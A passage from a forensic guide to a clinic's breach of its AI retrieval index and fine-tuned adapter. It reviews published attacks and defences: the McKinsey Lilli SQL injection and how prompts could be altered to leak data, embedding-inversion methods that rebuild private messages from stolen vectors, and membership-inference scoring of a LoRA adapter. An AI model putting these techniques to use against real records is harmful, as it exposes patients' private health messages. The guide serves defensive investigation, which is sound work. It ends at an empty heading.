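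An investigator is unlikely to get an alert about this kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a detector, caught only about 6% of their attack questions. Another detector caught more but wrongly flagged up to 88.1% of harmless questions. Retrieval logs are more useful. Someone extracting the contents of an index retrieves many different chunks, while someone checking one document keeps retrieving the same chunk with different questions. A nurse following up on one patient also retrieves the same chunk repeatedly, so the investigator has to check who was asking.

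### McKinsey's Lilli and the meaning of "no evidence"

Two accounts of a breach of Lilli, the AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, differ widely. The security firm CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that its AI agent found a flaw in Lilli on February 28, 2026. McKinsey had published documentation for more than 200 of the platform's endpoints (addresses that accept requests from other programs), and 22 of them required no login. One of these saved users' searches to a database. It handled the contents of each request safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command, so the agent could hide its own commands in the names, a form of SQL injection. Over 15 attempts, the agent used the database's error messages to work out how to get data back, and within two hours it could read and change the production database.

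CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million document chunks from Lilli's retrieval system. The agent also found 95 sets of prompts and model settings. CodeWall told McKinsey on March 1, McKinsey closed the endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its account on March 9. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the flaw. It added that the firm's investigation, supported by outside forensics specialists, had "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorized party.

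Both accounts could be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026), an independent commentary, separates what the agent could have reached, what it accessed and what it copied out. CodeWall's figures describe what the agent could have reached, and some may count database rows it never read. McKinsey's reply addresses only whether client data was accessed. CodeWall described seeing a real employee's identifier, which is not client data, so McKinsey's reply could still be true even if the agent read live records.

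An investigator has to look for every form of the data, as the dispute over the files shows. CodeWall had a list of 728,000 file names, and a person close to McKinsey said that the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Separate storage protects the original files but not the chunks made from them. CodeWall described the chunks as McKinsey's own research, and it is not public whether any contained client information.

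How much "no evidence" means depends on whether the evidence would exist if the access had happened. Let $p$ be the probability that the surviving logs would have recorded it. If a search of those logs finds nothing, then

$$\text{odds of access after the search}=\text{odds before}\times(1-p).$$

Suppose there was a 50% chance, before the search, that the attacker had accessed the data. With complete logs of every database command, the probability $p$ that the search would find evidence of any access might be 0.95, and finding nothing lowers the chance of access to about 5%. With no logs, $p$ is 0 and the chance stays at 50%. An investigator could write "we found no evidence" in both cases.

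McKinsey's sentence covers both CodeWall's agent and everyone else, and $p$ is probably very different for the two. McKinsey knew when the agent had been active and which flaw it had used, and the logs were only days old. The sizes of the responses would also put an upper limit on how much the agent took, as traffic volume does for the clinic's index, since a few short error messages could not have contained 46 million messages.

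Ruling out other intruders is much harder. CodeWall reported that Lilli had run for more than two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding a problem. If the flaw was there throughout, logs kept for 90 days would miss most of that time. Ordinary web server logs also tend to record the address of a request but not its body, where this attack hid its commands. McKinsey didn't say in its statement which logs the investigators searched or how far back they went, so an outsider can't tell whether $p$ was close to 1 or close to 0 for earlier intruders.

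McKinsey's statement covers only the reading of data. The agent could also have changed Lilli's prompts, and CodeWall claimed that such a change "leaves no log trail". The independent commentary disputes this, because database audit logs or saved versions of the settings could reveal the change. An investigator can check by comparing the current prompts with a backup from before the flaw existed. A changed prompt could also add to the list of exposed records. An attacker could use it to instruct the assistant to put private text into its answers to other people, and the attacker's own questions would show nothing unusual.

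The clinic has the same problem on a smaller scale. For the 3,000 soft-deleted messages, $p$ is 0 because flow logs don't record content, so a lack of evidence that the intruder read them is no reason to take them off the exposed list.

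## What text can be recovered from copied embeddings

The clinic kept no text on its index server, so the intruder can read the messages copied from there only by reconstructing them from their embeddings, a technique called embedding inversion. The intruder may hold all 43,000 vectors, because the 66 MB that left the server could have carried the whole index at one byte per number. Early inversion methods recovered only individual words, and in 2020 Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Newer methods can recover whole sentences.

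### How inversion works

Many later attacks build on vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker first trains two language models on millions of public texts and their embeddings. The inverter learns to write a text from a vector, and the corrector learns to improve a guess. The attacker can then work on the stolen vector $e$ of the lithium message:

1. The inverter writes a first guess $x_0$ from $e$, perhaps "Lithium makes my hands shake. Should I stop taking it?"
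2. The attacker runs the guess through $\phi$, the embedding model that the clinic used, and gets the vector $\phi(x_0)$.
3. The corrector takes in the stolen vector, the guess, the guess's vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a new guess $x_1$.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess's vector stops getting closer to $e$.

If $C$ is the corrector, each round computes

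$$x_{t+1}=C\big(e,\ \phi(x_t),\ e-\phi(x_t),\ x_t\big).$$

The difference $e-\phi(x_t)$ points from the guess's vector toward $e$. Here the guess lacks the raised dose and the word "tonight", and adding them should move its vector closer to $e$.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, retested the published models. On passages of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, none of the inverter's first guesses matched the original exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 59% did. When the program also kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one, 94% did, close to the 92% that Morris and colleagues had reported. Inverters can sometimes recover text that doesn't make sense, too. One for an older OpenAI embedding model recovered 36% of a set of easy passwords and 4% of the hard ones.

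Recovery depends heavily on passage length. That same inverter recovered only 8% of passages word for word when they averaged 81 tokens, though it still recovered most of the words, with an F1 score of 0.84. (F1 measures word overlap from 0 to 1 and falls for both missing and invented words.) It also recovered only 4.8% of short, 32-token passages. Morris and colleagues had reached 60.9% at that length with a different inverter, which they trained for it and didn't release. An investigator who downloads a public inverter and recovers almost nothing may have picked one trained on texts of the wrong length.

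### Attacks that need less preparation

Training vec2text for one embedding model took five million pairs of texts and vectors and two days on four graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) replaces this training with a search method called ZSinvert. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a sentence, and the program embeds each partial sentence and keeps the 30 whose embeddings lie closest to the stolen vector. When the sentence is complete, the program prompts the language model for similar sentences and searches again from there. An optional correction model then refines the result. The researchers trained it once, in ten minutes, on reconstructions from one embedding model, and it also improved results on three others.

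When the search was run on emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original email, depending on the embedding model. That criterion is easy to meet, because GPT-4 only had to say whether a reconstruction leaked "any information", and the topic alone would count. The reconstructions were often garbled. One kept a county's name, the fact that the writer was printing something, and the writer's excitement that a picture was making money. An attacker could use those details, although an exact-match test would give the reconstruction a score of zero.

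ZSinvert took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics processor. At that rate, inverting the clinic's whole index would take about 15 days. The method also needs access to the embedding model, and anyone can buy that access if the model is commercial.

ALGEN, from Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, suits an attacker who has a few texts together with their vectors. The attacker trains a text generator on vectors from an embedding model of their own, which took three hours on one graphics processor. The attacker then finds a matrix $W$ that maps the victim's vectors into the attacker's space, using the $b$ known pairs:

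$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{b}\left\|e_A^{\,i}-e_V^{\,i}W\right\|^2.$$

Here $e_V^{\,i}$ is the victim's vector for known text $i$, and $e_A^{\,i}$ is the vector for the same text from the attacker's own model. The fit is ordinary least squares, so it takes one calculation and no further training.

With one known pair of a text and its embedding, Chen and colleagues' reconstructions reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.10, only slightly above the 0.07 for vectors of random numbers. They nevertheless describe one pair as enough for a partly successful attack. The score passed 0.20 with 30 pairs and reached 0.41 with 1,000 pairs on two of OpenAI's embedding models. On one of those models, it fell to 0.19 when the stolen texts were of a different kind from the generator's training texts. A thousand pairs is still a small number, and an old backup that holds some messages beside their vectors would supply it.

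Zero2Text (2026) needs only the ability to send texts to the victim's embedding model and see the vectors, with no known text-vector pairs or training. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes it as fitting its mapping between the two embedding spaces during the attack.

### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Raelijohn and colleagues also show how to identify an unknown embedding model from search results alone. The attacker sends odd queries, such as strings of random letters, and compares the documents returned with those each candidate model would retrieve. Each mismatch rules out a candidate. The attacker needs a copy of the documents, so the method works on public collections such as medical journals but would fail on a clinic's private messages.

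The clinic's intruder had easier ways to identify the embedding model. A settings file on the index server may name it, so the investigator should look for that file on the disk image. The length of the vectors is also a clue, since two of OpenAI's embedding models return 1,536 numbers.

Some attackers will have a dump of vectors but no matching texts and no way to query the model that made them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for this case, vec2vec, which learns to translate the vectors into the space of a model the attacker does have. It is trained so that the translated vectors are hard to tell from that model's own, return to their starting point when translated back, and keep the same distances from each other. The attacker can then run an attack such as ZSinvert on the translated vectors.

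On ordinary text, between 82% and 100% of the translated vectors were closer to the right target than to any of about 8,000 others, depending on the pair of models. On hospital patient records, one pair of models still scored 100%, but another scored 1%. Jha and colleagues mostly trained on a million vectors from each model, but the clinic's index would supply only 43,000.

### Long chunks and rounded vectors

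Every embedding has the same size, so a long chunk has to lose detail. Seputis and Langerak used vec2text to reconstruct passages of about 127 tokens from three collections and measured word overlap with the originals of about 0.43. ZSinvert stayed at about 0.5 from 16 to 128 tokens. These passages were much shorter than the 800-token chunks that OpenAI's hosted index allows by default, so the tests give little evidence of how much of a long referral letter an attacker could reconstruct. The clinic is in a worse position than a hospital that indexes long letters, because the clinic stores each short patient message as one chunk.

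Two studies got different results for how much text can be recovered from rounded vectors. When Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to one byte, vec2text's BLEU score, which rates matching runs of words from 0 to 100, fell from 59 to 19 on one collection. Search quality didn't change. In their study of deleted vectors, Chakraborttii and colleagues found that rounding to one byte preserved 93% of the original ROUGE-L score and cutting to one bit per number preserved 59%.

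The studies' different starting points probably explain most of the gap. The first study began with reconstructions that were often nearly word-perfect, and a small error in the vector is enough to spoil those. The second began with loose reconstructions that scored 0.207, so there was little exact wording to lose. The 59% also overstates how much the one-bit vectors preserved, because vec2text still produced fluent generic sentences that scored about 0.073 even after heavy noise had completely wiped out the vectors. Counting only the score above 0.073, the one-bit vectors kept about 37% of the recoverable signal.

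Both teams used inverters trained on full-precision vectors, but an attacker could train one on rounded vectors. If the clinic's intruder sent copies with each number rounded to one byte, the investigator should expect fewer messages to be recoverable verbatim but about as much of their gist, and should test the rounded vectors as well as the originals.

### Health questions and a current commercial model

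*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, November 2026) is the study closest to the clinic's situation. They trained vec2text against two commercial embedding models and an older open one, using 8.8 million web passages. Training for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, from their embeddings. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

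| Texts | text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | mistral-embed (Mistral) | GTR-base (older, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The instructions are requests that people type to an AI system. The attack used at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate per round, so an attacker who used more rounds or kept more candidates might recover more text.

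Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the health row to the lithium message, although the message's length of 83 characters makes the row look like a good match. They picked the health texts by searching a public set of prompts for words such as "doctor" and "symptom", and none came from a patient's record. Many may follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which an inverter can complete easily. They ran no control with scrambled vectors, so it is unknown how much of the 47.4% came from the vectors and how much from the inverter's ability to guess common questions. They also trained each attack only once.

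The 47.4% figure is based on 800 texts, so its margin of error from sampling is only about 3.5 points either way. The kind of text matters far more, since the figure drops to 24.5% for general instructions.

### Deleted vectors and medical records

Chakraborttii and colleagues studied text more like a clinic's, and vectors that the owner believed were gone. They loaded 5,000 records into each of three vector search systems and tried to delete 500. Chroma kept all 500 deleted vectors in its index file. The graph index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function, so they read back all 5,000. They couldn't read Weaviate's storage format, but its files grew from 52.5 MB to 55.4 MB after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there but doesn't prove it.

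Researchers inverted deleted vectors with a public vec2text model and no extra training. From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, they recovered 46.4% of the places and 25.5% of the people's names. Some of those could have come from what the inverter had learned in training or from similar records that were still live, so the researchers checked the 50 most distinctive deleted records, whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data. They still recovered at least one name or place from nine of them.

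They also wrote 1,000 synthetic patient records with abbreviations and typing errors:

| Detail in the synthetic record | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4% |
| First name | 65.0% |
| Last name | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Drug | 3.4% |
| Date of birth, record number | 0% |

The gender figure is weak evidence because random guessing would get half the genders right. The names are stronger evidence because, when the researchers gave the inverter 200 vectors of random numbers, 42% of the outputs contained a person's name but none matched a real surname in the data.

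The attack almost failed on 100 real intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, a public hospital dataset with names removed, where its ROUGE-L score stayed below 0.01. The researchers attribute this to the inverter, which had been trained on Wikipedia-style text and couldn't write in physicians' shorthand. Further training on 43,324 medical transcripts and some of the intensive-care notes raised the score to 0.077. A wider search raised it to 0.232, but only on the records that the researchers retained, so that figure doesn't apply to all the notes.

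The study also claims that an attacker doesn't need to know the victim's embedding model. The researchers tested this by using other embedding models to compare finished reconstructions with the originals, but they didn't invert those models' vectors. When they ran their inverter on OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.020. An investigator who uses an inverter built for the wrong embedding model will badly underestimate how much text an attacker could recover.

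The clinic's patients write ordinary sentences, which are easier to invert than physicians' shorthand and probably harder than stock health questions.

### Testing the clinic's own vectors

At Elaasar and Lopes's rates of 24.5% and 47.4%, the attacker could recover about 10,500 to 20,400 of the clinic's 43,000 messages. Both numbers are extrapolations, not findings about the clinic, because the rates come from other people's texts, a particular attack and possibly a different embedding model.

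The investigator can do better, because the clinic has something the attacker lacks, which is the original text.

1. Choose 400 vectors at random from the preserved copy of the index, including soft-deleted ones.
2. Find the original message for each vector in the clinic's message system or backups. If the deleted messages have no surviving text, limit the sample to live messages and say so.
3. Build or choose an inverter for the clinic's embedding model and for short messages, keeping the 400 texts out of its training data.
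4. Invert the stored vectors, once as they are and once rounded to one byte.
5. Compare each reconstruction with its original.

Suppose the test recovers 120 of the 400, a rate of 30%. The 95% margin of error for a rate $\hat p$ from $n$ messages is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{400}}\approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 points either way. Across 43,000 messages that is about 11,000 to 14,800. The margin covers only the luck of the draw, and a stronger attack could push the true number above it.

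Sampling isn't always necessary. A single round of vec2text took Chakraborttii and colleagues 31 milliseconds per vector, and at that speed the whole index would take about 22 minutes. If the original texts survive, the investigator can invert every vector and list the patients whose messages were recovered, which a sample can't do. Sampling is useful when the output has to be graded by hand or the attack is slow. ZSinvert, for example, would need about three and a half hours for 400 vectors.

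vec2text and ZSinvert both send every guess back through the embedding model. If an outside company runs that model, the investigator will be sending reconstructed patient messages to that company.

### What counts as recovered

An attack can score poorly on text-matching measures and still expose sensitive information. Suppose it returns "My hands shake since they raised my lithium. Can I skip it tonight?" This fails an exact-match test if the original was worded differently, but the attacker has learned the drug and its side effect, and that the patient is considering skipping a dose. In the synthetic patient records, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.085, barely above what generic sentences score, but half the surnames were correct.

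A word-for-word match can also overstate the damage, since recovering "What time do you open on Saturday?" does little harm. The investigator should grade each reconstruction on the facts that matter, such as the patient's name, the diagnosis and the drug, and report a recovery rate for each fact. A person has to read the reconstructions, or at least check a program's grading.

Some reconstructions will match the original message by chance. Many of the clinic's patients may take lithium, and an inverter trained on clinic messages will mention it often. As a control, investigators can compare each reconstruction with a different patient's message and count the matches. If 30% of the reconstructions name the right drug and 8% name the drug in the other patient's message, chance could account for 8 of those 30 percentage points.

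The attacker has the same trouble telling a correct name from an invented one. Embedding the reconstruction and comparing it with the stolen vector is of limited help, because text with different wording can have a very similar embedding. On one embedding model, ZSinvert's reconstructions of the Enron emails had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but a word overlap of only 0.35. Only a similarity of almost exactly 1 confirms a guess.

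### Why a failed inversion sets no limit

An attacker can try each new recovery method on the copied vectors, and the history of one defence shows how fast these methods improve. Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a little random noise to each stored vector stopped vec2text while barely affecting search, and Seputis and Langerak confirmed this in 2025. An investigator who tested noisy vectors with vec2text in 2025 could have reported in good faith that little text was recoverable.

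Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, explained why vec2text failed and fixed the problem. In their setting, the embedding service adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, so both the stolen vector and the guess's vector are noisy. If the noise in each number has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the vector has $d$ numbers, the noise in the difference between the two vectors has a typical size of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $d=768$, that is 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one vector alone. As the guess gets close to the original text, the difference becomes mostly noise, which leads the corrector in the wrong direction.

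The fix is to train a second program to clean the vectors before they go to vec2text. Its training needs only noisy vectors, because a statistical formula can estimate the cleaning error from them. With the same amount of noise in the vectors, this raised the word overlap on medical questions from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.85 when there was no noise.

Published attacks can also perform worse than first reported. Zhang and colleagues reported that ZSinvert withstood noise, with a word overlap of about 0.54 on embeddings from a model called GTR. Wang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on noisy GTR embeddings and got 0.15. Their texts and settings differed, but the gap is a good reason to try several attacks on the clinic's vectors before reporting a low overlap.

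The lithium message takes 83 bytes to store as plain text, and its vector takes 192 bytes even at one bit per number. The vector is therefore not too small to hold the message, though that doesn't show that the message can be recovered.

### Defences and their cost to search

More noise would defeat the cleaning program, but it would also ruin the search. Chakraborttii and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ has to stay below about 0.02 to keep at least 80% of the correct top-ten results. At 0.02, the attack by Wang and colleagues still reached a word overlap of 0.72 on short web texts. At 0.048, the attack recovered very little of the text, but the search found only 55.8% of the correct results. Both teams used GTR embeddings, so the comparison is fairly direct.

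Chen and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried stops the ALGEN attack, but one of their tests looks more hopeful. They added noise by two methods designed to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output reveals about any one input. The reconstructions then scored between 0.11 and 0.13 on ROUGE-L, and random vectors scored 0.12, so the attack recovered essentially nothing. At the weakest privacy setting, sentence classifiers worked almost as well on the noisy vectors as on the originals. But the researchers didn't test search, which needs finer distinctions, or an attack that tries to remove the noise first.

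Other defences disguise the vectors with a secret. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every vector by a secret number gives no protection, because an attacker can rescale all the vectors to the same length. Rotating the vectors with a secret matrix works until the attacker finds the matrix. In the tests by Chakraborttii and colleagues, rotation cut the ROUGE-L score from 0.207 to 0.073, and undoing it brought the score back to 0.215. The search software needs the matrix to answer queries, so it usually sits in a settings file on the server, where an intruder with shell access, like the one at the clinic, could copy it.

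Feng and colleagues propose having a language model write several questions that each document could answer, then storing embeddings of those questions instead of the document's own. Search quality stayed close to that of an unprotected index. An attacker using vec2text recovered about 27% of the documents' words on average, or 34% if the attacker knew how the defence worked. The method suits long documents, where each question covers only a small part. It may do little to protect a one-line patient message, because a generated question such as "Can I skip a lithium dose if my hands shake?" reveals as much as the message did.

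Encryption is the surest way to protect vectors that nobody needs to search any more. Chakraborttii and colleagues built a system that gives each user a key. When a user asks for deletion, the system encrypts that user's vectors and destroys the key, leaving bytes that look random. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and vec2text recovered no names or other personal details from them. The system also signs a record of each deletion for auditors. Because the protection depends on the encryption, better inverters don't weaken it.

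The scheme has costs and gaps:

- The scrambled vectors stay in the search graph until someone removes them. In the tests, searches found 90.4% of the correct top-ten results in the meantime.
- Deleted keys can survive in an ordinary SQLite database, as other deleted rows do, so the researchers recommend keeping keys in separate secure hardware.
- An intruder with full control of the machine could read a key from memory before the system destroys it.
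- Live vectors remain readable, because the search has to compare them.
- Destroying a key does nothing to a copy that an attacker made earlier.

Because of the last gap, destroying keys now would not reduce what the intruder can recover from the clinic's data. If the clinic had used such a scheme before the breach and kept the keys off the index server, the intruder would have found random-looking bytes in place of the 3,000 deleted messages, but the 40,000 live messages would have been just as exposed.

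## Whether a stolen model reveals which records trained it

The clinic's intruder also took the LoRA adapter, and can use it to try to work out whether a particular message was among the 10,000 that trained it. This technique is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and tested it on data that included hospital discharge records.

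The adapter gives the intruder little extra help in confirming guesses about messages whose vectors were also copied, because a matching vector confirms a guess more reliably than any test on the weights. The adapter matters more if the 66 MB of traffic carried only part of the index, or in a breach where the thief took only a model.

### Two uses of the test

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes a model owner's internal audit from an outsider's claim about the model. An investigator may need to conduct such an audit or make such a claim.

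The clinic knows from its training manifest which 10,000 messages trained the adapter. It runs the test to measure how many of them a thief could confirm were used in training.

Without a manifest, the test result is evidence about whether certain data entered the model at all. An organization might suspect that an intruder slipped false records into its training folder, or that a supplier trained a model on stolen records. The calculation is the same, but an error can now lead investigators to accuse or clear someone wrongly.

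### Why the loss alone misleads

Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts. But the loss depends mostly on how predictable a text is, so it helps to compare the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's. Suppose the clinic's fine-tuned model has a loss of 1.8 on "Can I book an appointment for Tuesday?" and 3.1 on the lithium message, and the base model's losses were 1.9 and 4.0. The simplest attack, which flags any text with a low loss, would pick the appointment request. But fine-tuning lowered the loss on that request by only 0.1 and on the lithium message by 0.9, so the lithium message is more likely to be a training record.

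The corrected score subtracts one loss from the other:

$$S(x)=L_{\text{base}}(x)-L_{\text{tuned}}(x).$$

Anyone who can run a stolen adapter already has the base model, which is this reference model. Ran, He and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of theft in *LoRA-Leak*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned with LoRA on 8,000 medical exam questions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model raised the best attack's AUC from 0.689 to 0.775. The AUC is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record that wasn't used in training, so 0.5 is guessing.

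The comparison can still fail among the highest scores, which matter most to someone who wants few false alarms. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on medical questions and answers in which the AUC rose from 0.770 to 0.796, but the share of training records detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 4.2% to 1.8%.

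### How EZ-MIA scores a message

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, found that most of the evidence that a record was in the training data lies in the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only those tokens.

This happens because each training step raises the score of the correct token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. The increase is very small at $p=0.95$ but close to its maximum at $p=0.02$, where it leaves a trace even if the token never becomes the top guess. Records outside the training set get no such direct increase.

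For each token $x_t$, the attack computes the change that fine-tuning made,

$$\delta_t=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token. It then divides the upward changes by the downward ones over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of wrongly predicted tokens:

$$\text{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}}\max(-\delta_t,0)}.$$

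Suppose the model gets five tokens of the lithium message wrong, and their changes are +0.9, +0.4, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.2. The upward changes add up to 1.5 and the downward ones to 0.5, so the score, which is their ratio, is 3. A message full of rare words might have changes ten times as large in both directions, and it would also score 3. Using a ratio keeps texts with volatile probabilities from causing false alarms just because their changes are larger.

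The attacker flags a message if its score exceeds a threshold. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, an investigator scores messages that the model never trained on and sets the threshold so that 1% of their scores exceed it. The attack runs each message once through each of the two models and requires no training.

### Full fine-tuning leaks far more than LoRA

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 passages from XSum, a collection of news articles, and went through the data three times. Some runs changed all the weights and others used LoRA. The table gives the share of training passages that EZ-MIA detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

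| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The LoRA result for GPT-2 is barely better than guessing, which would detect 1%. But LoRA protects less as the model grows, and the clinic's adapter belongs to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 messages, so 17.6% is the most natural figure to start from.

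The attack's detection rate varied widely with the data and the model. On the same Llama-2 model tuned with LoRA, it detected 9.4% of a set of Wikipedia passages and 46.7% of a set of short news items. On three other LoRA-tuned models, detection rates were between 1.8% and 3.4% for the Enron emails, and 4.6%, 6.5% and 46.4% for medical abstracts.

Short messages are a particular worry for the clinic. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the texts that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged as training data averaged 94 tokens, while all the texts outside the training set averaged 363. The clinic's one-line messages are even shorter. With only a few wrong tokens, one chance change can change the ratio a lot, so the threshold has to be set using messages of similar length.

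Training settings also affect how much an adapter reveals about its training records, which is one reason to preserve those settings with the adapter. Ran and colleagues found that the best attack's AUC could approach 1.0 after ten passes through the data. Raising dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter during training, lowered the AUC by as much as 0.154 with little loss of quality. Lu and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter with a larger inner dimension leaked more. When they used differential privacy, which adds noise during training, every attack performed close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54.

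### Attacks that look elsewhere for the signal

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, explain why averaging over a whole text hides the evidence that it was used in training. Fine-tuning on clinic messages, for example, would make words such as "dose" and "appointment" far more probable in every clinic message, including those outside the training set, and a few such words can dominate the average. Their attack slides short windows along the text and calculates the share in which the base model's total loss is higher than the fine-tuned model's, so a window with a huge difference counts no more than one with a small difference. It repeats this with several window lengths and averages the results.

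Some of the clearest evidence that a text was in the training data came from tokens that fine-tuning had made less probable. Fine-tuning raises the probability of common words, which lowers that of others, but the drop is smaller in texts the model trained on. This fits EZ-MIA's score, which has these decreases in its denominator and so rises when they are small.

Lu and colleagues use a different signal. A model that has already trained on a text has little left to learn from it. In one of their experiments, a short burst of extra training lowered the loss by 0.368 on average for new records but by only 0.125 for old ones. An attacker can imitate that extra training by placing a related example $C_j$ in the prompt, such as a copy of the answer with some words masked. The attack, ICP-MIA, measures the largest gain over several such examples,

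$$G(x,y)=\max_j\big[\log p(y\mid C_j,x)-\log p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer. A small gain suggests a training record. ICP-MIA also works when the attacker sees only the model's words. A version that estimates the probabilities from the model's text output reached an AUC of 0.914 on the medical questions, so an intruder who never gets the model file may still be able to run a membership test.

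The published results are hard to rank because they come from different models, texts and training methods:

| Attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EZ-MIA | Llama-2 7B, LoRA, news | 17.6% at a 1% false-positive rate |
| ICP-MIA | Llama-3.2 3B, full fine-tuning, medical questions and answers | 17.2% at 1% |
| ICP-MIA | LoRA with an inner dimension of 32, then 64 | 5.8%, then 9.2% at 1% |
| Window-based | Average over eleven datasets | 14.6% at 1%, against 5.2% for the best older attack |
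| LoRA-Leak | Llama-2 7B, LoRA, medical exam questions | AUC of 0.775 |

The top two figures are nearly equal, but one is for LoRA and the other for full fine-tuning, which should be easier to attack. The LoRA-Leak figure can't be converted into a detection rate. In the tests by Ilić and colleagues, one model trained on Enron emails had an AUC of 0.886 and a detection rate of 3.3%, while Llama-2 on news had a lower AUC, 0.840, but a higher detection rate, 17.6%.

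The clinic can replace these borrowed figures with its own, since it has 30,000 live messages that it didn't train on (assuming all 10,000 training messages are still live). It should run several attacks on the preserved adapter, use the 30,000 messages to set a threshold for each attack, and count how many of the 10,000 training messages score above it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the 300 highest-scoring messages outside the training set, which is enough for a stable estimate. If the clinic picked its training messages from one site or one year, messages from other sites and years would make a misleading comparison group.

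### How many flags are right

Suppose the clinic's test matches the published LoRA figures of 17.6% detection and 1% false positives. In the clinic's audit of 40,000 messages, the test correctly flags 1,760 of the 10,000 training messages and wrongly flags 300 of the other 30,000, so about 85% of the flags are right.

Now suppose a thief has 100,000 health-related emails stolen from an email provider, and 500 of them had also been sent to the clinic and included in its training data. The same test flags 88 of those 500, but it also flags 995 of the others, so only 8% of the flagged emails were in the training data. As with the tests for documents in an index, flags become less reliable as real matches get rarer.

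In general, a flag multiplies the odds that a record is a training record by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after a flag}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

The factor for the clinic is 17.6. A stricter threshold helps somewhat, and full fine-tuning would have made the thief's search much more productive. The table applies the XSum rates for Llama-2 to the 100,000 emails.

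| Training method and false-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 1% | 88 | 995 | 8% |
| LoRA, 0.1% | 22 | 100 | 18% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1% | 495 | 995 | 33% |
| Full fine-tuning, 0.1% | 490 | 100 | 83% |

An attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a record was used needs much less evidence from the test. If a former colleague thinks there is an even chance that the clinic trained on a particular patient's message, one flag multiplies the odds by 17.6 and raises that chance to about 95%. The investigator should therefore report the detection rate along with the kind of attacker it assumes. The 1,760 messages count as recoverable records under the stated method because an attacker could confirm them. The clinic can list them from its manifest, but the attacker can't tell them apart from the 300 false alarms.

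A low false-positive rate is an average and guarantees nothing about any one record, according to *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025). The paper's method limits the share of flagged records that are wrongly identified as training data, which is more useful to anyone who intends to act on a list of names.

### Whether a flag can prove that a record trained a model

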